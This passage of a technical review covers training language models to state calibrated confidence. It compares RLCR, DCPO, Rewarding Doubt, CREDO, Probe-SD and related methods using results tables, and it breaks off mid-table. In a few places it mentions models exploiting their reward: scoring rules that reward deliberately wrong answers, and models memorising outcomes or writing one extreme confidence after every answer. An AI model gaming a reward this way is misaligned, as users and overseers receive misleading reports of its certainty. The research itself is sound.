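The advantage is the reward minus the group's average (0.13), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.60). The update makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move a token's probability. After this step, the model is more likely to answer 412 km, and the probability of stating 0.6 confidence after that answer rises slightly more than the probability of stating 0.9.

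When confidence is part of the reward, dividing by the standard deviation can remove the size of a calibration error from the advantage. Suppose four responses give the same right answer with g = 0.6, and three of them state 0.6. The fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 whether it states 0.65 or 1.0. Damani and colleagues therefore left the division out, reasoning that this might help on badly miscalibrated examples.

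### What online training adds and costs

Online training scores the model's current answers, including new kinds of wrong answer that fixed pairs don't cover. The rewards are also graded, so across many groups a large error counts for more than a small one, at least without the division. In an ablation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, replacing on-policy training with off-policy training raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.223 and cut accuracy on mathematics from 60.8% to 56.3%.

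The calibrator has to score every sampled response. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions with 32 responses each, so a calibrator in the same set-up would make 640,000 predictions. That is a manageable load for a small text-reading model but a heavy one for a fact-checker.

A probe takes even less compute, but it reads activations that training is changing, so its scores may no longer be valid. Developers could run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model while that copy reads the new responses. A text-reading calibrator doesn't depend on activations, but it too was fitted to the old model's answers. As the answers change, developers need to grade a fresh sample periodically to check that g still matches accuracy.

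### Rewarding Doubt: fix the answer and train the confidence

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA with the logarithmic score. The model answers a question, then states its confidence from 0 to 10. Training treats the answer as fixed text and uses PPO, an older relative of GRPO that typically trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing responses within a group.

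The logarithmic score can reward deliberately wrong answers, as explained earlier, but here the reward never applies to the answer tokens. Accuracy was 63.1% before and after training. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

The results were less consistent on questions from other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed about the same (0.282 before, 0.293 after). Calibration also varied between models. After training on TriviaQA, Qwen-2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.91 but an ECE of 0.148, so its confidence scores separated correct from incorrect answers very well but still needed rescaling.

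### RLCR: train the answer and the confidence together

RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, applies one reward, y − (c − y)², to the whole response, where c is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model reasons, answers, analyzes what might be wrong with its answer, and then states c.

The best policy under this reward provably gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right. The proof doesn't guarantee that GRPO will find that policy, or that the model will stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

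After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B was 62.1% accurate with RLCR and 63.0% accurate with a reward for correctness alone. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other datasets, its ECE averaged 0.21, which is still large but less than half the correctness-only model's 0.46. RLCR lowered ECE less for some models, such as Qwen3-8B, where ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

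Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

### Trained confidence against a separate predictor

Both papers also fitted a separate predictor of correctness. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a probe, and Damani and colleagues used the large classifier described earlier. These predictors provide the closest available evidence on how an external calibrator compares with outcome training.

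| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: predictor | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| TriviaQA | MedQA | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
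| BigMath | Three mathematics sets | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| BigMath | Five other datasets | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the predictors scored answers from differently trained or prompted models. Still, stated confidence trained on outcomes ranked answers better in six of the seven rows, and its advantage was usually larger on unfamiliar datasets. A model trained to copy one of these predictors would probably have done worse there than RLCR did.

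Mathematics is the exception, because the classifier detected a signal there that RLCR had not taught the model to state. A calibrator might have helped, but Damani and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model before RLCR, using 500 of its own solutions with analyses of the uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, the same as the classifier's.

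The fine-tuned model lost accuracy on other subjects, scoring 43.8% compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### When a calibrator is still useful

A calibrator is most clearly useful when graded answers are scarce. Suppose developers have 5,000 graded answers and 100,000 questions that nobody has graded. Outcome training can use only the graded answers, while a calibrator fitted to them can also score answers to the ungraded questions. Those questions have to resemble the graded ones, because the predictors in the table transferred poorly. None of these experiments compares the two methods with the same limited number of labels, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

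An accurate calibrator gives a much steadier reward than a single outcome, but this is a weaker reason to use a calibrator with GRPO, which already samples many answers to each question. If those answers can be graded, their success rate is also a fairly steady target and requires no extra sampling. The calibrator then helps mainly when the sampled answers differ and the question's success rate is a poor guide to whether any one of them is correct.

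Long answers are a better case for an external calibrator, since a paragraph with ten claims has no single outcome. Bani-Harouni and colleagues graded each item in list answers against a reference list. On QAMPARI, where each question has several right answers, this cut ECE from 0.53 to 0.08 and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69. Ordinary prose has no such list, so LoVeC used a fact-checker to rate each sentence, which makes the fact-checker a calibrator.

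### Whether right-or-wrong labels are enough

A possible objection to outcome training is that a model can't learn a probability from a single label, because a right answer gets the label 1 whether its chance of being right was 60% or 90%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* makes a milder claim, that labels on single responses are insufficient because they are noisy and push the model towards extreme values.

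The penalty, not the labels, pushes confidence towards the extremes. The proof about noise in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* uses the absolute gap |c − y|, which, as shown earlier, favours a confidence of 0 or 1. With the same labels, the squared gap averaged over many similar answers is smallest at c = p.

So an impossibility result for the absolute gap, or for any other improper penalty, would not extend to training on binary labels in general. This is consistent with the results of Rewarding Doubt and RLCR, which both used binary labels and reached ECEs of 0.02 and 0.03 on their own datasets. Their AUROCs were well above 0.5, so the models were not stating the same confidence for every answer.

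The objection is right that binary labels require a lot of data. If training repeats each question many times, the model can also memorise the outcomes and state a confidence of 0 or 1, which scores well in training but badly on new questions.

### The conflict between answering and stating confidence

In the GRPO example, response 4 states a confidence of 0.5 in a wrong answer, and the calibrator gives that answer 0.2. The 0.5 is much better than the 0.9 in response 3, but the update makes it less likely because the answer is wrong. The update also makes the 0.9 in response 1 more likely because the answer is right, even though 0.9 is too high. These effects partly cancel out over many groups, but they make confidence slow to learn.

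*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes DCPO, which gives each response two advantages. The one from correctness applies only to the reasoning and answer, and the one from the confidence reward applies only to the confidence tokens. The example below shows how this affects the four responses, using the negative squared gap −(c − g)² as the confidence reward.

| Response | Answer and c | One shared advantage | Answer tokens | Confidence tokens |
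|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 km, 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 412 km, 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 380 km, 0.9 | −1.30 | −1.00 | −1.70 |
| 4 | 380 km, 0.5 | −0.64 | −1.00 | 0.41 |

The preference for 0.6 over 0.9 after the answer 412 km is now much clearer, and the 0.5 in response 4 gains probability. Response 1 still gets a positive advantage for its 0.9 because GRPO compares it with the much worse 0.9 in response 3. This adds noise but little bias, since the long-run result depends on 0.6 gaining more than 0.9 after the same answer.

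The paper also offers a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict. If a model is overconfident, and its confident responses are more often right, then making those responses rarer lowers both average confidence and accuracy. The proof treats the confidence of each response as fixed. It also holds accuracy constant when deriving how to reduce calibration error, although raising accuracy would also reduce an overconfident model's error. If calibration error is the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, accounting for the change in accuracy is enough to remove the conflict. The conflict is therefore not inevitable, though the practical problem of shared credit remains.

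DCPO's own confidence reward penalizes the absolute gap between c and a smoothed target, 0.5 × (the group's accuracy) + 0.5 × y. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy, but a model that can't tell which of its answers are right does best by stating the median target, 0.8. Without smoothing it would do best by stating 1, so smoothing reduces the distortion caused by the absolute gap but doesn't remove it. Using the squared gap instead would remove it. The paper's proof that separate training leads to calibration assumes a proper score, so it doesn't cover the absolute gap.

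In practice, DCPO was more accurate and slightly better calibrated than RLCR. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 when trained with DCPO, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 with RLCR. Giving the whole response one advantage cut DCPO's accuracy to 57.3% and roughly doubled its ECE to 0.258. Some of the test sets are tiny, such as the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems. But RLCR also lost accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where it solved 26.7%, compared with 31.4% for DCPO and 32.0% for training on correctness alone.

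In the same experiments, removing the group's accuracy from the target raised ECE only from 0.128 to 0.138, though accuracy fell by two percentage points. Removing the individual outcome, which is a binary label, raised ECE to 0.209. The binary labels therefore contributed more to calibration than the group's accuracy did.

Other results make the case for separation less clear. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model with each method, accuracy on mathematics was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with a correctness reward alone, so combining the two rewards did not visibly reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues also tested a separated version, in which they took a model already trained on correctness and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. But that model started with nearly all its confidence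 between 0.9 and 1.0, which may explain the poor result better than the separation does.

### When the model nearly always says 0.9

Online training can only reinforce confidence values that the model samples. Suppose the correct confidence for a certain kind of question is 0.6, but the model states 0.9 in 99.8% of its responses and 0.6 in the other 0.2%. Only about 1.6% of groups of eight responses will include a 0.6. In the other groups, every response states 0.9, so the model gets no evidence that a lower value would have received a higher reward.

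Wang and colleagues quantify this for a model that chooses among a fixed set of confidence values. The gradient on each value's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, equals that probability times the difference between the value's expected reward and the average reward. In this example, the gradient for 0.6 under the Brier reward is 0.002 × 0.09, or 0.00018. If the model stated 0.6 on 20% of its responses, the gradient would be 0.0144, about 80 times as large.

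Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC, because the model moved probability between a few confidence values it used often instead of learning which answers were doubtful. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning:

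1. The researchers replace the confidence in each response with the target described earlier, halfway between the question's success rate over 50 answers and the response's own outcome.
2. They draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions every time or never.
3. The model trains on the confidence in all the responses, but on the reasoning and answer only in the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

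With a success rate of 60%, the targets are 0.8 and 0.3, as in DCPO. Wang and colleagues prove that such targets keep p as the best confidence under any proper score, but their fine-tuning uses the ordinary next-token loss. This loss trains a model that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones to write 0.8 on some responses and 0.3 on others. That would be poor calibration in a finished model, but it is a good starting point for online training because both values now appear in the groups.

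The table shows three online methods with and without this warm start. The models trained on mathematics, and each figure is an average over eight datasets.

| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
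| DCPO | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.73 |

Accuracy also rose slightly for all three. On other subjects, the warm start alone cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from the original model's 0.66 to 0.61. Online training supplied most of the ability to rank unfamiliar answers.

The calibrator's score g could replace the mixture of success rate and outcome as the target in a similar warm start. This would remove the need for 50 graded samples per question. The balancing step would probably still be necessary, because many calibrators' scores also cluster near the top of the scale when the model is usually right. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

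### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that the problem comes from sampling the number as text. If a model should state 0.7 but writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average is right, but it still loses 0.04 per answer under the squared gap. It can avoid this loss by always writing the same number after a given response. They found that trained models used only a handful of values, and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. Because the number is sampled, the model also learns from the reward only how good the number was, not whether it should have been higher or lower.

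Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its confidence, the software reads the probabilities of these two tokens at the next position and computes

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)) = σ(z_H − z_L)

where z_H and z_L are the model's raw scores for the two tokens. This c can take any value between 0 and 1, and it changes smoothly with the model's weights. Training can therefore minimise (c − t)² directly, where t is a target like DCPO's, so each example shows which way to move c and by how much. Reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the analysis. CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome differs most from c, on the reasoning that surprises have more to teach.

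Fan and colleagues report the best accuracy and calibration among the methods they compared on mathematics and code. They also prove that the smoothed target pulls c towards the question's average, so c loses some of the model's information about the individual answer. For example, suppose the model could estimate that an answer is 90% likely to be right, on a question it gets right 60% of the time. With eight responses per question and equal weights, the best confidence under this target is 0.77 rather than 0.9.

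A calibrator would fit easily into this design, because g can replace t. The model would then learn from a graded target through an exact gradient, without having to sample the right number first. Learning could still be slow if c starts near 0 or 1, since the gradient contains the factor c(1 − c), which is 0.25 at c = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at c = 0.99.

The disadvantage is that the response text no longer includes the confidence. Software has to read it from the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A user who sees only the response gets an analysis without a number. Developers can insert the number into the response, but then every system that runs the model needs the extra code. If the model sampled one of the two tokens, the user would see "high" or "low" instead of a graded estimate.

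Much of the benefit may be available while the model still writes its confidence as a number. If the scale has only eleven values and each is a single token, the training software can read all eleven probabilities and calculate the average squared gap and its gradient exactly, as ConfTuner does with outcomes. But a value with very little probability still gets a very small gradient, so a model that nearly always writes 0.9 would need a warm start here too.

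## Removing the calibrator at inference

After training, the developers switch the calibrator off, and the model has to state its confidence without it. This works only if the model's activations contain the information behind the calibrator's scores, training teaches the model to express that information as a number, and the training questions resemble the ones users ask. In the fullest published test, the model kept most of the benefit of a probe after the probe was removed, but it was trained with supervised fine-tuning rather than a reward for agreeing with the calibrator.

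### What a model can learn from a calibrator

Suppose the calibrator searches for documents about a river before it scores an answer. The model can tell well-known rivers from obscure ones, but it encodes nothing else that affects g. Half of the answers are about well-known rivers, and half are about obscure ones.

| Kind of river | g for half of the answers | g for the other half | Mean of g |
|---|---|---|---|
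| Well known | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Obscure | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The variance of g over all the answers is 0.09. The difference between the two means accounts for 0.04 of this, and the variation within each kind of river accounts for the other 0.05. The same split exists for any calibrator. If h is everything the model encodes about a question and its answer, then

Var(g) = Var(E[g | h]) + E[Var(g | h)]

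The model can learn E[g | h], the average score of the answers it can't tell apart. It can match the remaining variation only by memorising the score of each training answer, which doesn't help with a river that wasn't in the training data.

Under the squared gap, the model would therefore state 0.8 for well-known rivers and 0.4 for obscure ones. The following results hold if every value of g in the table is the true probability.

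| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrator | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Trained model | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Removing the calibrator raises the Brier score by 0.05, which is exactly the variance that the model can't learn. All three sources are perfectly calibrated, so their ECE is zero and doesn't reflect this loss.

A probe is the easiest calibrator to remove because it computes g only from the model's activations. Calibrators that use outside evidence are harder to remove. A fact-checker may find a document that gives a different length for the river, and a calibrator that compares several models' answers may find that all the others say 380 km. Either would be a good reason to doubt 412 km, but the model being trained has access to neither, so it can learn only that answers about obscure rivers often fail such checks.

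Developers could estimate the learnable part before training by fitting a linear probe on the model's activations to predict g, then measuring how much of g's variance the probe explains on new questions. In the river example, a perfect probe would explain 44%. This check is a proposal, and it could underestimate the learnable part because a linear probe may miss some of what the activations encode.

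### Probe-SD: from a probe to a stated number

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, removed a probe in this way. They fitted it to graded answers from Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, on about 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The probe reads the activations after the model finishes reasoning and just before it writes its answer. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe's ECE was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, a factual question set the probe was not trained on, the figures were 0.014 and 0.529.

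Their method, Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation), moves this signal into the model's text in six steps:

1. The original model answers each training question 20 times, at a high sampling temperature so that the responses vary.
2. The probe scores every response, and a script converts the scores to whole numbers from 1 to 100.
3. The script overwrites the confidence after the answer, and any confidence figure in the reasoning, with the new number. It leaves the answer and the rest of the text alone.
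4. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rates how well the wording fits the new number. The script goes through the responses to a question, starting with the one whose score is closest to the question's average, and keeps the first that gets the top rating.
5. The researchers fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-14B, from before its instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses. The loss gives extra weight to the final confidence.
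6. The finished model runs without the probe.

In one case, the original model answered that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the training text keeps York as the answer but changes the confidence to 66. The model therefore trains on its own wrong answers, but with more suitable confidence values.

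The filter in step 4 removes responses whose wording contradicts the stated confidence, such as "definitely true" followed by a confidence of 35. It could also remove many confidently worded mistakes, which the probe corrects the most. On Qwen, though, the first or second response considered usually passed.

In a variant called Probe-SD-Q, every response to a question gets the average of the probe's 20 scores for that question. Averaging suits the probe, which is much better at recognising hard questions than at comparing answers to the same question. Its AUROC within questions was only 0.65 across the four test sets.

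The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. "Other sets" is the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open (questions people typed into a search engine) and SimpleQA (very hard factual questions). The probe's averages come from its scores on the original model's answers.

| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
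| Original model, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Probe-SD-Q | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| The probe itself | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.814 | 0.117 |

Probe-SD cut ECE on the other sets from 0.542 to 0.113, and question-level labels cut it to 0.099. The model kept most of the probe's benefit after the probe was removed, although the probe would have done somewhat better on these sets. Isotonic regression was excellent on TriviaQA, where Xi and colleagues fitted it, but its ECE on the other sets was more than twice that of Probe-SD. They fitted the curve on questions that the model answers correctly 73% of the time, while the model's average accuracy on the other sets is 26%.

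The overwritten numbers caused the improvement. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on responses with the original numbers, ECE on the other sets was still 0.522. Probe-SD lowered confidence selectively. On the tenth of TriviaQA questions where the original model stated the least confidence, training lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.30, closer to the probe's 0.19. On the tenth where it stated the most, the original model, the probe and the trained model all averaged close to 0.99. Probe-SD also improved Ministral-3-8B, lowering ECE on the other sets from 0.634 to 0.140, or to 0.089 with question-level labels.

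### A comparison without a calibrator to remove

ConfTuner reaches similar results by training directly on outcomes. The model answers a question, and the training software reads the probability qᵢ that it gives to each confidence value i from 0 to N. The loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might write. *ConfTuner* proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to p. If p is 0.667 and the scale runs to 100, that value is 67.

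In the original experiments, which trained models on HotpotQA, the improvement in calibration depended heavily on the model. ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Models trained to state percentages also ranked their answers better than the baselines did when asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, so they had learned something more general than which numbers to write.

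In Xi and colleagues' comparison, Probe-SD had the lower ECE, while ConfTuner had the better AUROC and Brier score on the datasets other than TriviaQA. Part of Probe-SD's advantage came from starting with the base model. When it started from the same checkpoint as ConfTuner, its ECE on those datasets was 0.135, slightly worse than ConfTuner's 0.125, though its ECE on TriviaQA was still lower. ConfTuner was run only once, so small differences are weak evidence. These results give developers who have 10,000 graded questions no clear reason to train on a probe's estimates rather than on outcomes.

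Probe-SD does have a practical advantage with reasoning models. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning. After ConfTuner training, the final confidence differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28% of those responses, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD. This happens because ConfTuner's loss applies only to the final number. In a typical case, the model settled on about 60% in its reasoning and then gave a final confidence of 20%.

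### Why more accurate labels trained a worse model

Xi and colleagues also tried a simpler label, empirical accuracy, which is the fraction of the 20 sampled answers that were right. With ten samples, its typical error in estimating how often the model answers a question correctly was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the average probe score. But the model trained on empirical accuracy had an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets, twice that of Probe-SD.

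The two kinds of label differ in how they rank the training responses and in the values they use. Empirical accuracy is exactly 0 or 1 for many questions, while the probe's scores are less extreme. To separate these effects, the researchers combined the ranking from one kind of label with the values from the other. They sorted the responses by empirical accuracy, then gave the highest-ranked response the highest probe score, the next one the next highest, and so on. They also made the reverse combination and trained a model on each set of labels.

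| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical accuracy | Empirical accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 |
| Empirical accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 |
| Probe | Empirical accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The probe's values alone halved ECE on TriviaQA but did not reduce it on the other sets. The probe's ranking alone achieved about 70% of the improvement on those sets. So the probe's labels help mainly through how they rank the responses, even though that ranking is a less accurate guide to the model's success rate.

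Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because the probe computes it from the model's activations. Empirical accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the activations don't encode. In the river example, these differences are the variation within each kind of river.

Two other findings support this explanation. On 1,000 training questions, the correlation between a trained model's stated confidence and the labels it was trained on was 0.92 for the probe's labels and 0.86 for empirical accuracy. The difference was largest on questions that the model almost never got right, where stated confidence differed from the training labels by an average of 0.14 with the probe's labels and 0.27 with empirical accuracy. On new questions of this kind, about 0.4% of answers were correct, but the average stated confidence was 0.29 after training on empirical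 accuracy and 0.18 after training on the same set of values assigned according to the probe's ranking.

Sampling noise in empirical accuracy is a less likely explanation, because it is largest for questions with a success rate near 50%, and those contributed almost none of the difference in Brier score. The experiment still doesn't prove that the activations lack the missing information, because it covers only one model, and the probe used the reasoning model's activations, while training started from the base model.

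The same pattern appeared on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Here, each of two probes scored only questions that the other had trained on, so memorised scores could not explain the result. Empirical accuracy was again a much better estimate, with an error of 0.07 against 0.26, but the model trained on it had an ECE of 0.109, compared with 0.023 for Probe-SD. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question, the ECEs were 0.130 and 0.058, respectively.

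The more accurate of two calibrators therefore won't necessarily train the better model. Developers who have the resources can compare them more directly by doing a small training run with each.

### Replacing repeated samples

Measuring agreement among sampled answers for every user takes a lot of compute, so agreement is a natural signal to train into a model. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and grouped the answers that meant the same thing. They used isotonic regression to convert each answer's frequency into a probability of being right, then divided the probabilities into five levels, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They then fine-tuned the model to give its answer with the matching phrase. The frequencies and the fitted curve form an external calibrator, which the fine-tuned model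 doesn't need at inference.

The trained Llama-3.2-3B had an AUROC of 0.743 on MMLU, compared with 0.548 for prompting and 0.646 for a method that samples 20 answers and groups them by meaning every time it runs. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, its AUROC was 0.784, compared with 0.545 for prompting.

Recalibration helped a great deal. Without it, AUROC on SocialIQA was 0.680. It probably helped by moving targets between the five levels, since a rising curve can't change their order.

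Compared with prompting, training reduced accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points in all four combinations of model and dataset. This may be partly because the models learned to imitate wrong answers. In a separate test on a smaller model, adding up to three wrong answers per question raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but reduced accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%. Wang and colleagues' warm start avoids this risk by training on the confidence in wrong responses but not on the answers.

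The method also lost its advantage when the model had already been trained on the calibration questions. Hager and colleagues compared two versions of T5, an older language model, only one of which had been trained on those questions. The trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 on the version without that exposure, against 0.667 for recalibrated token probabilities. On the other version, the token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.892 against 0.873. Developers often can't tell what data a model was pretrained on, so public benchmarks are a risky source of calibration questions. Hager and colleagues tested each model on the kind of questions it had been trained on and left other subjects to future work.

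The preregistered study in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows that the choice of training examples can spoil this kind of transfer. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not train on wrong answers. Fine-tuning on these lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The planned rule for this outcome was to stop.

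The filter had removed nearly every low-confidence example. Almost all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model could reduce its loss by writing 95% after every answer.

A later experiment, outside the preregistered plan, used all 2,000 questions. AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose to 0.774. In a control that shuffled the same targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the model had learned which questions should get which target. But the model stated only 5% or 95% confidence, about equally often. About 22% of the answers at 5% were right, and about 77% of those at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The targets explain this too, since the model got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong.

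The rescue shows that a small model can learn to separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, but not that it can learn graded confidence. The result comes from one model and one training run. Accuracy was still 7.5 points below the original, so part of the gain in AUROC could come from the change in the answers. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

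*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes the method as keeping about three quarters of the ten-sample signal, which had an AUROC of 0.999. This comparison is misleading because that signal counts correct samples, which requires the answer key. The best probe on the original model's activations is a fairer standard. It reached 0.837, so the trained model came closer to what those activations encode than the comparison with 0.999 suggests.

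### Supervised fine-tuning and the gap reward

Probe-SD and Uncertainty Distillation train the model on text to copy. They show that a model can learn to express a calibrator's signal in its stated confidence this way, but not that it would learn to do so from a reward for agreeing with the calibrator.

Xi and colleagues tried reinforcement learning before they settled on supervised training. They used GRPO with a correctness reward and a Brier term, sampling 32 responses to each question. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The likely reason, which Wang and colleagues identified, is that a model that almost always writes high numbers gives the reward few lower ones to reinforce. Because Xi and colleagues tuned these runs only lightly and based the reward on outcomes, the runs don't test the gap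 reward either.

Other experiments favour reinforcement learning. In LoVeC, supervised training on the preferred responses did worse than DPO or GRPO. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares two supervised methods with GRPO, using RLCR's reward for GRPO, on five sets of factual questions. GRPO had an ECE of 0.036 and got 27.4% of the questions exactly right. The supervised methods had ECEs of 0.204 and 0.226 and got 21.1% to 22.4% right, compared with 24.5% for the original model. But their targets differed from Probe-SD's, and the swapped labels show that the target can matter as much as the training method. One supervised method used the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer as its target, and the other used four broad levels of confidence.

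In theory, a gap reward should work better than supervised training when the model can't learn part of g. Suppose the model from the river example is trained to copy g as text. For obscure rivers, half of the targets are 0.7 and half are 0.1, so the ordinary next-token loss teaches the model to write each about half of the time, and on new obscure rivers it chooses between them at random. Its overall Brier score is then 0.25, worse than always writing 0.6, and its ECE is 0.15. The squared gap would teach it to write 0.4 for obscure rivers, which would give an overall Brier score of 0.20.

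The MMLU experiment shows signs of this scatter. Across repeats of the same prompt, confidence had a standard deviation of 0.20 for the model trained on empirical accuracy and 0.09 for Probe-SD. Empirical accuracy might therefore work better as the target of a squared-gap reward than it did as text for the model to copy.

Developers could use Probe-SD as the warm start and then train online with the gap reward, which would penalise the scatter. None of these experiments tests this combination.

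### What training changes inside the model

If the signal already exists, training should change how the model writes its confidence and leave most of its other computation unchanged. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* tests for this pattern in a model whose ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

One test compared the original and trained models' predictions at every token. The predictions differed mainly at the digit that states the confidence, and hardly at all during the reasoning. Another test used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models' activations arrange the same inputs. A value of 1 means the arrangements match. At the confidence digit, the value was close to 1 at every layer.

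For comparison, the same paper describes a model trained to write a marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. That model's later layers changed progressively, which shows that the measure can detect a larger change and makes the result for stated confidence more convincing.

The researchers also converted each layer's activations into the confidence digit they would predict. In the original model, the last layers predicted high numbers for both right and wrong answers. After training, these layers predicted low numbers for many wrong answers.

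These results fit the idea that training sharpens an existing signal, but they don't establish it. A small change in the activations can have a large effect on one digit, and the alignment measure could miss that change. Probe-SD provides more direct evidence. On TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.948 before any fine-tuning, and the trained model's stated confidence reached 0.928, so the existing signal was enough to explain the trained model's performance.

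### Whether a probe still finds more than the model states

Fitting a new probe after training is another way to check how much the model has learned to express. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* does this for Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics with DCPO, which rewards confidence based on outcomes. The paper trains the probe on about 4,000 questions from one dataset and tests on 580 answers to competition problems from other datasets.

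| Model | AUROC: probe | AUROC: best alternative | ECE: probe | ECE: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DCPO | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
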